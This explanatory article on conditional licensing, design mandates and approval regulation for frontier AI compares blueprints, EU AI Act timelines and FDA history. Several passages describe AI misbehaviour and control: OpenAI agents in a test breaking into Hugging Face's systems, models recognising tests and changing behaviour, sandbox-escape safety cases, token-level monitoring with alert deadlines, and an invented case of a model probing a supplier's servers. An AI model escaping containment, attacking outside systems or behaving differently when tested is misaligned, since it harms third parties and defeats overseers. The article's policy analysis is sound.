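# Conditional licensing and design mandates as alternatives to risk regulation for advanced AI

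## What are conditional licensing and design mandates alternatives to?

Conditional licensing and design mandates are legal tools for controlling technology. Under conditional licensing, nobody may carry out an activity until a public authority permits it, and the permission covers only stated uses or depends on stated safeguards. The authority can change or withdraw the permission if the safeguards fail. A design mandate legally requires a product to have, or lack, a particular feature. Governments have used both tools for decades on medicines, aircraft and cars. People disagree about whether governments should use them on advanced AI, especially frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached).

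American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). But laws on the safety or fairness of AI systems have mostly been less strict than licensing. They require developers to assess the risks of their own systems, reduce those risks and keep a record. These are risk-based rules, meaning that the duties are scaled to the danger and developers largely carry them out themselves. Such rules are one kind of risk regulation, which is law that seeks to measure, reduce and partly accept the risks of a technology, mostly before harm occurs. Whether licensing counts as an "alternative" depends on whether it is being compared with risk-based rules or with risk regulation as a whole.

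The law on cars illustrates the basic tools. Drivers need a licence, which may carry a condition, such as wearing glasses. The rule that every new car must have seat belts is a design mandate. Liability is the duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm one has caused, so a driver who dents a neighbour's car must pay for the repair. Lawyers also distinguish rules that act before harm occurs (ex ante), such as brake inspections, from those that act afterwards (ex post), such as liability.

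Some ex ante rules leave the design open. A performance standard sets a result, such as a maximum stopping distance, and lets the manufacturer choose the brakes. A management-based rule requires a plan. For example, a restaurant must write down how it keeps food cold and then follow that plan. Most risk-based rules for AI are management-based.

### One crash, told as harm and as risk

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski compared five laws, bills and guidelines from the European Union and the United States and found them converging on risk regulation. She explains what that choice means by describing the same accident in two ways.

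In March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. If we treat the crash as a harm, there is one victim and one person to blame, the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She had been streaming a video on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Treating the crash as a risk shifts attention to the badly built system. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one, although people who watch a reliable machine alone are known to stop paying attention. It had also overridden Volvo's automatic braking to avoid false alarms. Volvo's tests indicated that the braking would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20.

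The tools would have applied at different points in this case. A licence to test on public roads could have required the second operator as a condition. A design mandate could have forbidden Uber from overriding the brakes. Liability applied afterwards, through the settlement.

Supporters of acting before harm occurs point to the weaknesses of lawsuits. Courts struggle to trace cause and effect through an opaque system, programmers often cannot foresee what it will do, and the expertise needed to prove a case is expensive. Some harms, such as a loss of privacy, stay hidden for years or are spread across so many people that no one person has reason to sue. And some decisions, such as how much efficiency to give up for fairness, affect everybody, so an agency or a legislature may be better suited to make them than a court settling a dispute between two parties.

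### The toolkit

Kaminski sorts the tools of risk regulation into three groups. Precautionary tools rest on the idea that nobody should use a technology until someone has shown it to be safe enough. They include bans, licences and regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a new product under supervision and with some protection from enforcement. The US Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines, based on safety and efficacy data, is a precautionary licence (lawyers call this approval regulation). Assessment and mitigation tools allow the technology to go ahead but require the developer to analyse and reduce its risks, usually through an impact assessment. Post-market tools, such as monitoring, recalls, revocable licences and failsafe modes, apply once the product is in use.

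Conditional licensing draws on all three groups. Kaminski defines it as licensing for use only in certain circumstances or with promised guard rails. Requiring permission is precautionary, the guard rails are mitigation, and the regulator can later shut down a use that breaks its conditions. Design mandates also fit more than one group. Kaminski mentions design requirements that would be imposed before release, and lists compulsory kill switches among the neglected tools for limiting damage once a system has gone wrong.

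None of the five texts Kaminski compared contained a true licensing regime. The closest to a conditional licence was in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in the US Congress, which would have let companies set their own conditions. Most of the texts relied on assessment and mitigation, much of it self-supervised, which Kaminski calls risk regulation "lite".

In the abstract posted on SSRN, an online repository of academic papers, Kaminski (2022) describes conditional licensing, liability and design mandates as risk regulation tools that lawmakers had failed to consider. On her account, they are alternatives to light, self-assessed risk regulation, not to risk regulation as a whole. Some scholars use "risk regulation" more narrowly, for assessment and mitigation alone or even just for cost-benefit analysis, and by that definition a licence falls outside it. The narrow usage is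 tidier, but it obscures the fact that an authority that grants licences still has to judge risks. Licensing changes who makes that judgement and whether the product can be sold in the meantime.

### Four models with one name

Two laws can both require an impact assessment but for quite different purposes. Kaminski traces this to four models of risk regulation, each with its own history.

One model of risk regulation, developed in American agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s, is quantitative. It requires a regulator to measure a harm before acting on it, usually by weighing costs against benefits. Another uses assessment as democratic oversight. The US National Environmental Policy Act, for example, requires an environmental impact statement before a project starts, published so that the public can debate it. A third model, which spread from the Hampton Report, a British government review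 of 2005, allocates the regulator's own time. Officials score firms or activities by risk and send inspectors where the scores are highest. The fourth is enterprise risk management, the internal cycle by which a company finds and controls its own risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) promotes it through voluntary guidance.

These aims can conflict. A company that expects to publish its findings may look less hard for problems, which is the usual argument for keeping assessments private. But a private assessment is useless for public debate. The third model matters most for licensing, because Kaminski thinks its impact assessments probably derive from centralised licensing. There is still a check before sale, but the firm carries it out. Her example is the EU's AI Act.

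### The EU AI Act as an example

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules grow stricter as risk rises, and *Risk levels*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* illustrates the four tiers with examples. The Act bans uses in the top tier, such as social scoring. In 2026 legislators added systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to the banned uses, effective 2 December of that year. High-risk uses, such as recruitment, lending and the diagnosis of disease, must meet requirements on testing, transparency and human supervision to enter the EU market. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI. Spam filters and video games, in the lowest tier, carry no duties. General-purpose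 models fall under separate rules.

A provider uses a conformity assessment to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Kaminski, who worked from the 2021 draft, found two routes. Where a failure could injure someone, a private inspection company known as a notified body examines the system. Where the danger is mainly to fundamental rights, as with hiring software, the provider reviews its own compliance. The adopted Act broadly keeps this division. Kaminski calls the arrangement licensing "ultra-lite". Self-assessment puts some pressure on providers, since a regulator can later compare a system's performance with what the provider wrote, but no outsider has to approve a self-assessed system before it is sold.

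The Act goes beyond self-assessment, though. Its bans and sandboxes are precautionary. Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments kept this duty.

Those amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The stand-alone systems had been due to comply on 2 August 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell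 firms in detail how to comply, were not ready. The European Commission had asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by August 2025, but they missed the deadline.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could therefore stay outside it indefinitely. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by contrast, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus merely gave the EU more time.

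Both complaints are relevant to licensing. Legislators can postpone a licensing law as easily as any other. Once the law is in force, however, a product can't go on sale until the standards are ready, so the developer bears the cost of any delay. Under the EU's approach, the product goes on sale even if the standards are late, which leaves the risk with the public.

### What risk regulation does badly

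Kaminski's most fundamental objection is that risk regulation is built on the assumption that the technology will be used. She borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for the habit of fixing a system so that people can use it, without first asking whether they should. Amazon built a recruitment program in 2014, discovered a year later that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and decided on its own not to use the program. Light risk regulation encourages a company to fix such a program and seldom requires the company to abandon it.

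Risk regulation also has trouble with harms that are hard to quantify. An agency can set a limit for a toxic chemical and test for it, but this is harder to do for fairness. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research that found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. The draft EU Act required tests against "probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asks how anyone could set one for dignity or autonomy. Rare disasters are also hard to quantify, because complex systems tend to produce many small failures and a few enormous ones, and nobody can measure the enormous ones in advance.

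When the data can't settle a question, experts make policy choices and present them as scientific findings. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, named this the "science charade". For example, American regulators who had to turn the results of animal studies into safe doses for people settled on a factor of one hundred, a decision about how much caution to apply that looked like a measurement. Kaminski sees the same danger in the EU's reliance on private standards bodies, which end up deciding contested questions about rights.

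Her last objection is that risk regulation usually pays nothing to the people who get hurt. Regulators also lose what they could learn from lawsuits, since each new case can reveal where their standards fall short. Regulation can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices pre-empted, or displaced, claims under state law.

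Conditional licensing and design mandates would only partly meet these objections. A licence meets the first, because an authority can refuse it, but does much less about the second and third. A licensing authority must still decide how safe is safe enough, and it can present that policy choice as science as easily as anyone else. A design mandate reduces what an inspector has to measure, since a seat belt is either there or not, but someone must first choose which feature to require, and that is also a policy choice. Neither tool compensates people who are harmed, which requires liability.

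### Where liability belongs

Scholars disagree about whether liability is part of risk regulation, and Kaminski has classified it both ways. The SSRN abstract of Kaminski's 2023 article includes liability in the risk regulation toolkit. The abstract published with the article omits that sentence, and the article's conclusion lists liability among solutions "beyond risk regulation".

The disagreement comes from two ideas of what liability is for. Scholars influenced by economics see it as a way of changing behaviour. A company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to prevent them, so a rule applied after an accident reduces risk beforehand. On this view liability is a tool for managing risk, and Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens list it as one of four, alongside risk analysis, precaution and resilience. The other tradition sees liability as a right to redress for a wrong that one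 party has done to another. A lawsuit determines who was responsible for a single past injury, whereas risk regulation addresses future harm across whole populations. Both descriptions are accurate, but for comparing policies it is more useful to keep liability separate from licences and mandates, because only liability requires an injury and a claimant before it can operate.

### Why Kaminski would keep it

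Kaminski still does not want to abandon risk regulation. Some of her reasons are political and explain only why it will probably last. Companies have carried out impact assessments under the EU's data protection law since 2018, NIST had already built its guidance around risk management, and campaign groups had backed impact assessments they designed themselves. On the merits, she argues that AI harms also fit other kinds of law poorly, for the same reasons that make lawsuits difficult.

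She uses hiring software, health care algorithms and self-driving cars as examples, and says little about frontier models. Some of her criticisms apply easily to those models, notably the one about disasters that nobody can measure in advance. Others, such as the difficulty of defining fairness, matter less when the feared harm is a cyberattack or a weapon. She doesn't draft a licensing scheme, because the article is mainly a diagnosis. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she advises regulators to move away from their narrow focus on impact assessments, or at least to add other tools.

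## What would a conditional licence require of an AI developer?

Kaminski does not design a licence, but others have tried to. Any licensing law has to specify who must apply, what the licence permits, who has to prove what, what conditions attach to approval, and how the authority can later revise its decision. The existing schemes differ on nearly all of these points.

### Four blueprints and what became of them

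The idea of approving software the way governments approve medicines goes back at least to Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, wanted a single federal agency to keep the most complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. Congress never created the agency. As interest in an "FDA for AI" later grew, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, warned that such a system could decline into "check-box certification" and distract regulators from the enforcement powers they already have.

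In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that providers give a public authority a written justification for each high-risk system and obtain its authorisation. They wrote the paper while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and considered the Act's conformity assessments a "timid" start. EU legislators did not adopt this authorisation requirement.

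In September 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for an AI law centred on a licensing body. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year (Inside Privacy, 2023). A year later the framework was still only a proposal, according to its entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023).

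ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023 into licensing regulators. It is a campaign document, with American and international versions, from a group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI.

In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal published a framework, not yet a bill, that would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, much as banks do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The scope and timing of any new AI law are uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House after the midterm elections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

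The table compares the four blueprints. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the computing used to train a model is usually measured in FLOPs.

| | Tutt | Malgieri and Pasquale | Hawley-Blumenthal framework | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Makers of the most opaque, complex and dangerous algorithms | Providers of high-risk AI, largest first | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses | Developers training above 10²⁵ FLOP, data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and builders of applications |
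| What they must show | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use, and measures against misuse | Security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability | Working programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reports | Plans to reduce risk, including shutdown procedures |
| What follows a yes | Penalties for use outside the approval | Audits and renewals | Audits | Shutdown orders, loss of licence, deletion of systems and prosecution |

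### Who has to apply

ControlAI sets its licensing thresholds at 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10¹⁷ operations per second for a data centre. The data centre threshold is low. A facility exactly at the limit would have to run without a break for 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore covers facilities far smaller than a developer would need to train a frontier model in a few months, which makes it harder to avoid a training licence by spreading the work across several unlicensed sites.

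Compute is a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts. But a more efficient method can produce an equally dangerous model with less compute. To address this, ControlAI proposes banning certain capabilities outright, even in models below the threshold.

The threshold for needing a licence could also be financial. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which proposes lighter rules than a licence, would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Malgieri and Pasquale instead suggest starting with systems that affect more than a million people. Both approaches spare start-ups. However, Malgieri and Pasquale point out that a small company can sell a high-risk product, such as software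 that scores students, so they favour lighter duties for small firms over exemptions.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules based on capability. Capability is closest to what people worry about, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, and by then much of the training is over. Categories of capability also become outdated. Tutt suggested a scale from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to Type 4, an algorithm that can improve itself. Type 2 was a "black box" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Almost every large language model now on sale would be at least a Type 2, so the scale would no longer separate the worrying models from the rest.

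A sensible law would probably use compute or spending to determine who has to submit a model for testing, and the test results to determine how strict the licence is.

### What the permission covers

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages that could each need a licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would obtain a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a developer could get one licence before it starts and keep it by meeting requirements along the way. A third design requires a licence only for deployment but makes it depend on how the developer trained the model.

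The choice matters because some dangers arise before release. Smith's example is that a foreign government could steal a model from a poorly protected data centre before any customer had used it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A licence required only for public release would not have covered that test.

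A developer's internal use of its models is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies risk assessments to released models, but covers internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI has since gone further and now requires one safety review before employees can use a research model and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A licensing authority could adopt these two checkpoints instead of creating new ones.

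A licence can also cover a single use of a model rather than the whole model. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research that used machine learning to detect tremors, invisible to humans, in the mouse movements of people who had searched Microsoft's Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme, a health care provider could get a licence to use this software for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to use it to discriminate against people with the disease could not.

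This works well for a diagnostic tool but less well for a general-purpose model, which may have thousands of uses. Under ControlAI's plan, anyone building an application on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose and sector. Applications that are substantially similar to licensed ones, with no significant gain in capability, would get automatic approval. This would spare the regulator a lot of paperwork, but much would depend on who decides what counts as similar.

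### Who has to prove what

Malgieri and Pasquale would presume high-risk AI unlawful until the provider shows that its system meets the requirements. They find a similar rule in EU data protection law, which requires organisations that process personal data to demonstrate their own compliance. Tutt likewise expects the company to run studies that satisfy the agency.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose experts test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and disagree about the results. Under a licence, the model stays off the market until the developer settles the doubt. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the model could be sold unless the Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge that it posed a grave, near-term risk.

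The Hawley-Blumenthal framework would require a developer to maintain four programmes, covering risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and adverse incident reporting. This is softer than its reputation as a licensing plan suggests, because a company could run all four conscientiously and still produce a dangerous model. Lighter AI laws commonly impose the same management-based duties, but the framework adds an important safeguard, an independent body that can audit the applicant and withhold the licence.

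### The safety case as an application

A conditional licence could require a developer to file a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a training run, the main claim might be that continuing will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory. The developer could argue that the model can't escape its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), that monitors would detect an attempt in time for staff to stop it, and that training isn't making such attempts more likely. The results of deliberate attacks on the sandbox might support the first of these smaller claims, the share of known kinds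 of misbehaviour that the monitors catch might support the second, and reviews of the training data might support the third. A good safety case also lists the assumptions each claim depends on, such as the absence of a live internet connection.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documents should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November it had introduced them into its own process.

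OpenAI's guidelines describe a procedure for reviewing a safety case, according to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another member of staff looks for weaknesses in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected training.

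All of those vetoes belong to OpenAI's own executives, so this is still self-regulation. But few changes would turn the procedure into a licence application. The developer would send the authority the safety case, the dissent report and the training team's response. The authority would have its own experts examine them and would hold a veto. It could then write the safety case's assumptions into the licence as conditions. If the safety case depends on the model having no live internet access, the licence would forbid that access, and connecting the model would be a breach even if no harm resulted.

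An obvious weakness of safety cases is that the applicant writes them. A developer will choose the argument that makes its product look best, and both the developer and the regulator may fail to anticipate what actually goes wrong. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Before the attack, a safety case that relied on the sandbox might have looked convincing.

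### How safe is safe enough?

Tutt proposed requiring the maker of a self-driving car to show, with 95% confidence, that the car was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a standard based on American driving in 2012. Even a car that had no fatal accidents would have to drive about 265 million miles to pass. If a car's true rate were exactly 1.13, its chance of covering n hundred million miles without a fatal accident would be e^(−1.13n), which falls to 5% when n is about 2.65.

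Car accidents are common enough to count, but a regulator can't wait for a few engineered pandemics to learn how often frontier models cause them. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and somebody must judge how much doubt is acceptable.

The blueprints offer limited help with that judgement. Malgieri and Pasquale list five requirements but acknowledge that the grounds for refusing a licence still need work. ControlAI would instead ban some systems outright: those that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, those that can escape their designated environment, those that improve other AI, and those whose developers can't make a safety case for their dangerous capabilities. Bans save the regulator from weighing harms against benefits, but these are hard to apply. For example, OpenAI's guidelines recommend using AI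 agents to find and repair faulty training environments so that models don't learn to cheat. Read literally, a ban on AI improving AI could forbid that safety measure.

### Why conditions can beat a yes or a no

Because the tests are imperfect, an authority that can only approve or refuse will make serious mistakes both when it approves models and when it refuses them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose developers apply for licences for 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and misses 0.5 dangerous ones.

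If the authority refuses every model the test flags, it turns away about two safe models for every dangerous one. It also gives a clean licence to one dangerous model for every 200 applications. A stricter threshold would catch more dangerous models but also flag more safe ones.

In this example, the authority can also grant a licence limited to vetted customers. Fully releasing a safe model gives the public 1 point of benefit, and fully releasing a dangerous one does 10 points of harm. Limited release keeps 40% of the benefit and prevents 95% of the harm. These values are also invented. For the 14 flagged models, the options compare as follows.

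| Decision | Benefit from 9.5 safe models | Harm from 4.5 dangerous models | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release all without limits | 9.5 | 45 | −35.5 |
| Release all with limits | 3.8 | 2.25 | +1.55 |

Limited release is the best option only within a certain range of harm. It breaks even with refusal when a dangerous model causes about 17 points of harm. At 100 points, the limited licences would produce a net loss of 18.7, so the authority should refuse. Refusal would also be better at the original 10 points if the limits prevented only 80% of the harm. Conditions are therefore best suited to harms that are serious but containable, and a licensing law must still allow the authority to refuse a licence.

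Conditions also help with the dangerous models that the test misses. If a developer must monitor its model after release and report problems, the authority has a second chance to find the mistake. This matters more for AI than for most products, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells researchers to track this. Smith adds that leading developers still discover new capabilities in their models after deployment.

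### Five kinds of condition

Access limits restrict who may use a model and for what. Tutt imagined an authority approving a cruise control algorithm for motorways only. Malgieri and Pasquale would consider licensing facial recognition to find terrorists but not to catch speeding drivers or benefit cheats. For a frontier model, a licence might name the permitted customers, exclude certain tasks or keep the model off the internet.

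Security conditions guard against theft of the model and against harm the model could do to the outside world. Smith suggests secure buildings and hardware, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and protection for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. ControlAI would require data centres to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training system.

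Licence conditions can be most exact for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face attack. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for signs such as data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary is at stake and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing it monitors. A regulator could copy the two time limits into a licence and use the logs to check that the developer met them. The 20% estimate would also give the regulator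 some idea of what the condition would cost a developer.

The authority learns what went wrong from incident reports. The Hawley-Blumenthal framework includes them, along with a public database showing when significant incidents occurred. A reporting rule should count near misses as incidents, set a deadline, and specify who else must be informed. OpenAI's guidelines would have developers inform affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish their findings after an investigation.

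Financial cover means insurance or money set aside to compensate people harmed by a developer's model. Unlike the other four requirements, it does little to contain the model directly.

Some of these conditions resemble design mandates, since an authority can require a shutdown mechanism in a licence just as a legislature can require one by statute. But the authority can tailor a licence condition to one model and change it a month later.

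### After the licence is granted

A company can obtain a licence by making promises and then stop keeping them. Malgieri and Pasquale therefore want regular audits and renewals, which they compare to the eyesight checks that older drivers must pass to keep their licences. Jayapal's charters would last ten years, though executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Ten years is a very long time in AI, so a licence for a single model would need a much shorter term, or a rule that any significant increase in capability reopens it.

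An authority needs several levels of response when something goes wrong. It can change a licence's conditions, suspend the licence while it investigates, or revoke it. The regulator ControlAI proposes could also order a developer to shut down a model. In the international version of the proposal, ControlAI also wants the regulator to be able to delete a company's systems and pursue the company under criminal law if it breaks the prohibitions. A government can have the power to suspend AI development without a licensing system. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary halt or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

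Withdrawing a popular product also hurts its users. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, a chatbot that many people used as a companion, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right but note that many users suffered emotional distress. They use the episode to argue for checks before release, when nobody yet depends on the product. Such distress is also a reason to start with a small release and, where possible, to suspend only the dangerous functions.

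A developer that loses its licence could lose its business, so it needs a way to appeal. Neither the Hawley-Blumenthal framework nor ControlAI's proposal describes an appeal process. Tutt discusses whether an agency should enforce its rules before its own administrative judges or in the ordinary courts, and favours letting it choose. The hardest question is whether a model can stay in use while its developer appeals a suspension. Allowing this could defeat the purpose of the suspension if the court case is long, but forbidding it could let a mistaken regulator ruin a company before any judge hears the case. One compromise is to let the suspension take effect immediately but require a hearing within weeks.

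Licensing needs a competent authority to run it. Smith considers the US Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new agency, but thinks the choice matters less than whether the body has technical staff, computing resources and the ability to act quickly. ControlAI, like Malgieri and Pasquale, would fund the authority partly through fees from applicants.

### An invented licence from start to finish

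The company, model and figures in this example are invented. Calder, a developer, has trained a model called Heron that is very good at finding flaws in software. Heron's training run exceeded the legal compute threshold, so Calder needs a licence to release the model. In January, Calder applies for a licence to sell Heron to everyone.

In its safety case, Calder argues that customers can use Heron to test their own software without putting anyone else's at serious risk, because Heron will have no live internet access and monitors will catch any attempt to attack an outside system. The dissent report accepts the point about internet access but disputes the one about monitors. Calder had tested the monitors only against known types of attack, and they still missed 8% of those attacks.

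In April the authority refuses a general release and grants a limited licence for 12 months. Calder may supply Heron to 40 named organisations, which may use it only on their own software and without live internet access. Calder must keep the weights in one approved data centre. It must respond to alerts within 30 minutes or pause the session, report incidents within 72 hours and carry $500 million of insurance.

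In July an engineer at one of the 40 customers connects Heron to the internet to download software. Heron starts probing the servers of one of the customer's suppliers. Calder's monitors raise an alert after 12 minutes, but the employee on duty has gone home and nobody pauses the session for five hours. Calder then takes six days to tell the authority. The supplier has lost no data and suffered no damage, so it has little to sue over, but Calder has broken three conditions of its licence.

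On the day it receives the report, the authority suspends Heron's ability to run programs and use other tools. Customers can still ask Heron to read their code and suggest repairs. Calder appeals and blames the engineer. A tribunal hears the case three weeks later, with the suspension still in force. It agrees that the customer made the connection, but finds that the unanswered alert and the late report were Calder's fault.

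The authority then changes the licence. Calder must now block internet connections itself instead of relying on its customers' promises, and sessions must pause automatically if nobody answers an alert within 30 minutes. Fifteen customers get the tools back once an outside auditor has tried and failed to get around the block. The other 25 have to wait until the renewal in April, when Calder can also ask for a wider release, with nine months of logs to support the request.

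## What has approval regulation achieved for drugs, aircraft and reactors?

Governments have licensed drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers how much of that experience applies to frontier AI. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has also written a history of drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

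Under one definition, approval regulation combines compulsory testing with a veto. The regulator uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as selling the product. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would gather on its own, so the firm runs more trials. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have good reason to maintain a good relationship with the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier AI developers release new models so often that they would have the same incentive, perhaps a stronger one.

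### Where frontier AI fits badly

The first difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise is that an AI model is a less stable product than a drug. A drug is one molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients who took it. After a model is released, its users can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to new tools, and either can change what it is able to do. The regulator has to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, and whether a finding about one version applies to the next. A drug that fails its trials is also harmless in storage, whereas a thief can run a stolen model, so Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, ask whether some approvals should come before training.

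The range of firms involved also makes approval regulation harder to apply to AI. The developers of the leading models are well known, but many other companies build products on those models, often without the expertise or access to test them properly. AI also has no profession that stands between developers and users the way doctors stand between drug manufacturers and patients.

Drugs are easier to test than frontier AI because reviewers mostly know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and enough patients to estimate how often it happens. Kaminski's point that nobody can measure rare disasters in advance applies to frontier AI, and some of the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with the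 stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

A regulator must also check that firms do the tests. American agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face far less scrutiny than banks. Even the FDA struggles to enforce testing. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research within five years.

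A developer might evade regulation by training a model in secret or moving to a country with weaker rules. The scale of frontier training makes enforcement easier, because large data centres are hard to hide and high costs keep the number of developers small. Cheaper training methods would weaken both advantages. Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement as one of the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI, along with the lack of large samples and well-defined risks.

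### How the FDA got its veto

They do not think these obstacles are permanent. The FDA's own powers grew slowly. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but gave it no veto over new ones. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Under that law, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s while she asked for more data, and the United States escaped most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well.

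Advances in pharmacology and statistics made these later powers workable, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulation could develop in a similar way. Registration, incident reports and shared testing methods would come first, and regulators would learn from them what a licence should require. Competition between countries for business need not lower standards. European countries once approved drugs more easily than the United States but moved towards the American rules.

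Proponents of learning gradually acknowledge that it is a weak approach to the most severe AI risks, which could leave a situation that is hard to escape. The drug deaths of 1937 led to a better law, and an engineered pandemic might do the same, but the harm would be intolerable.
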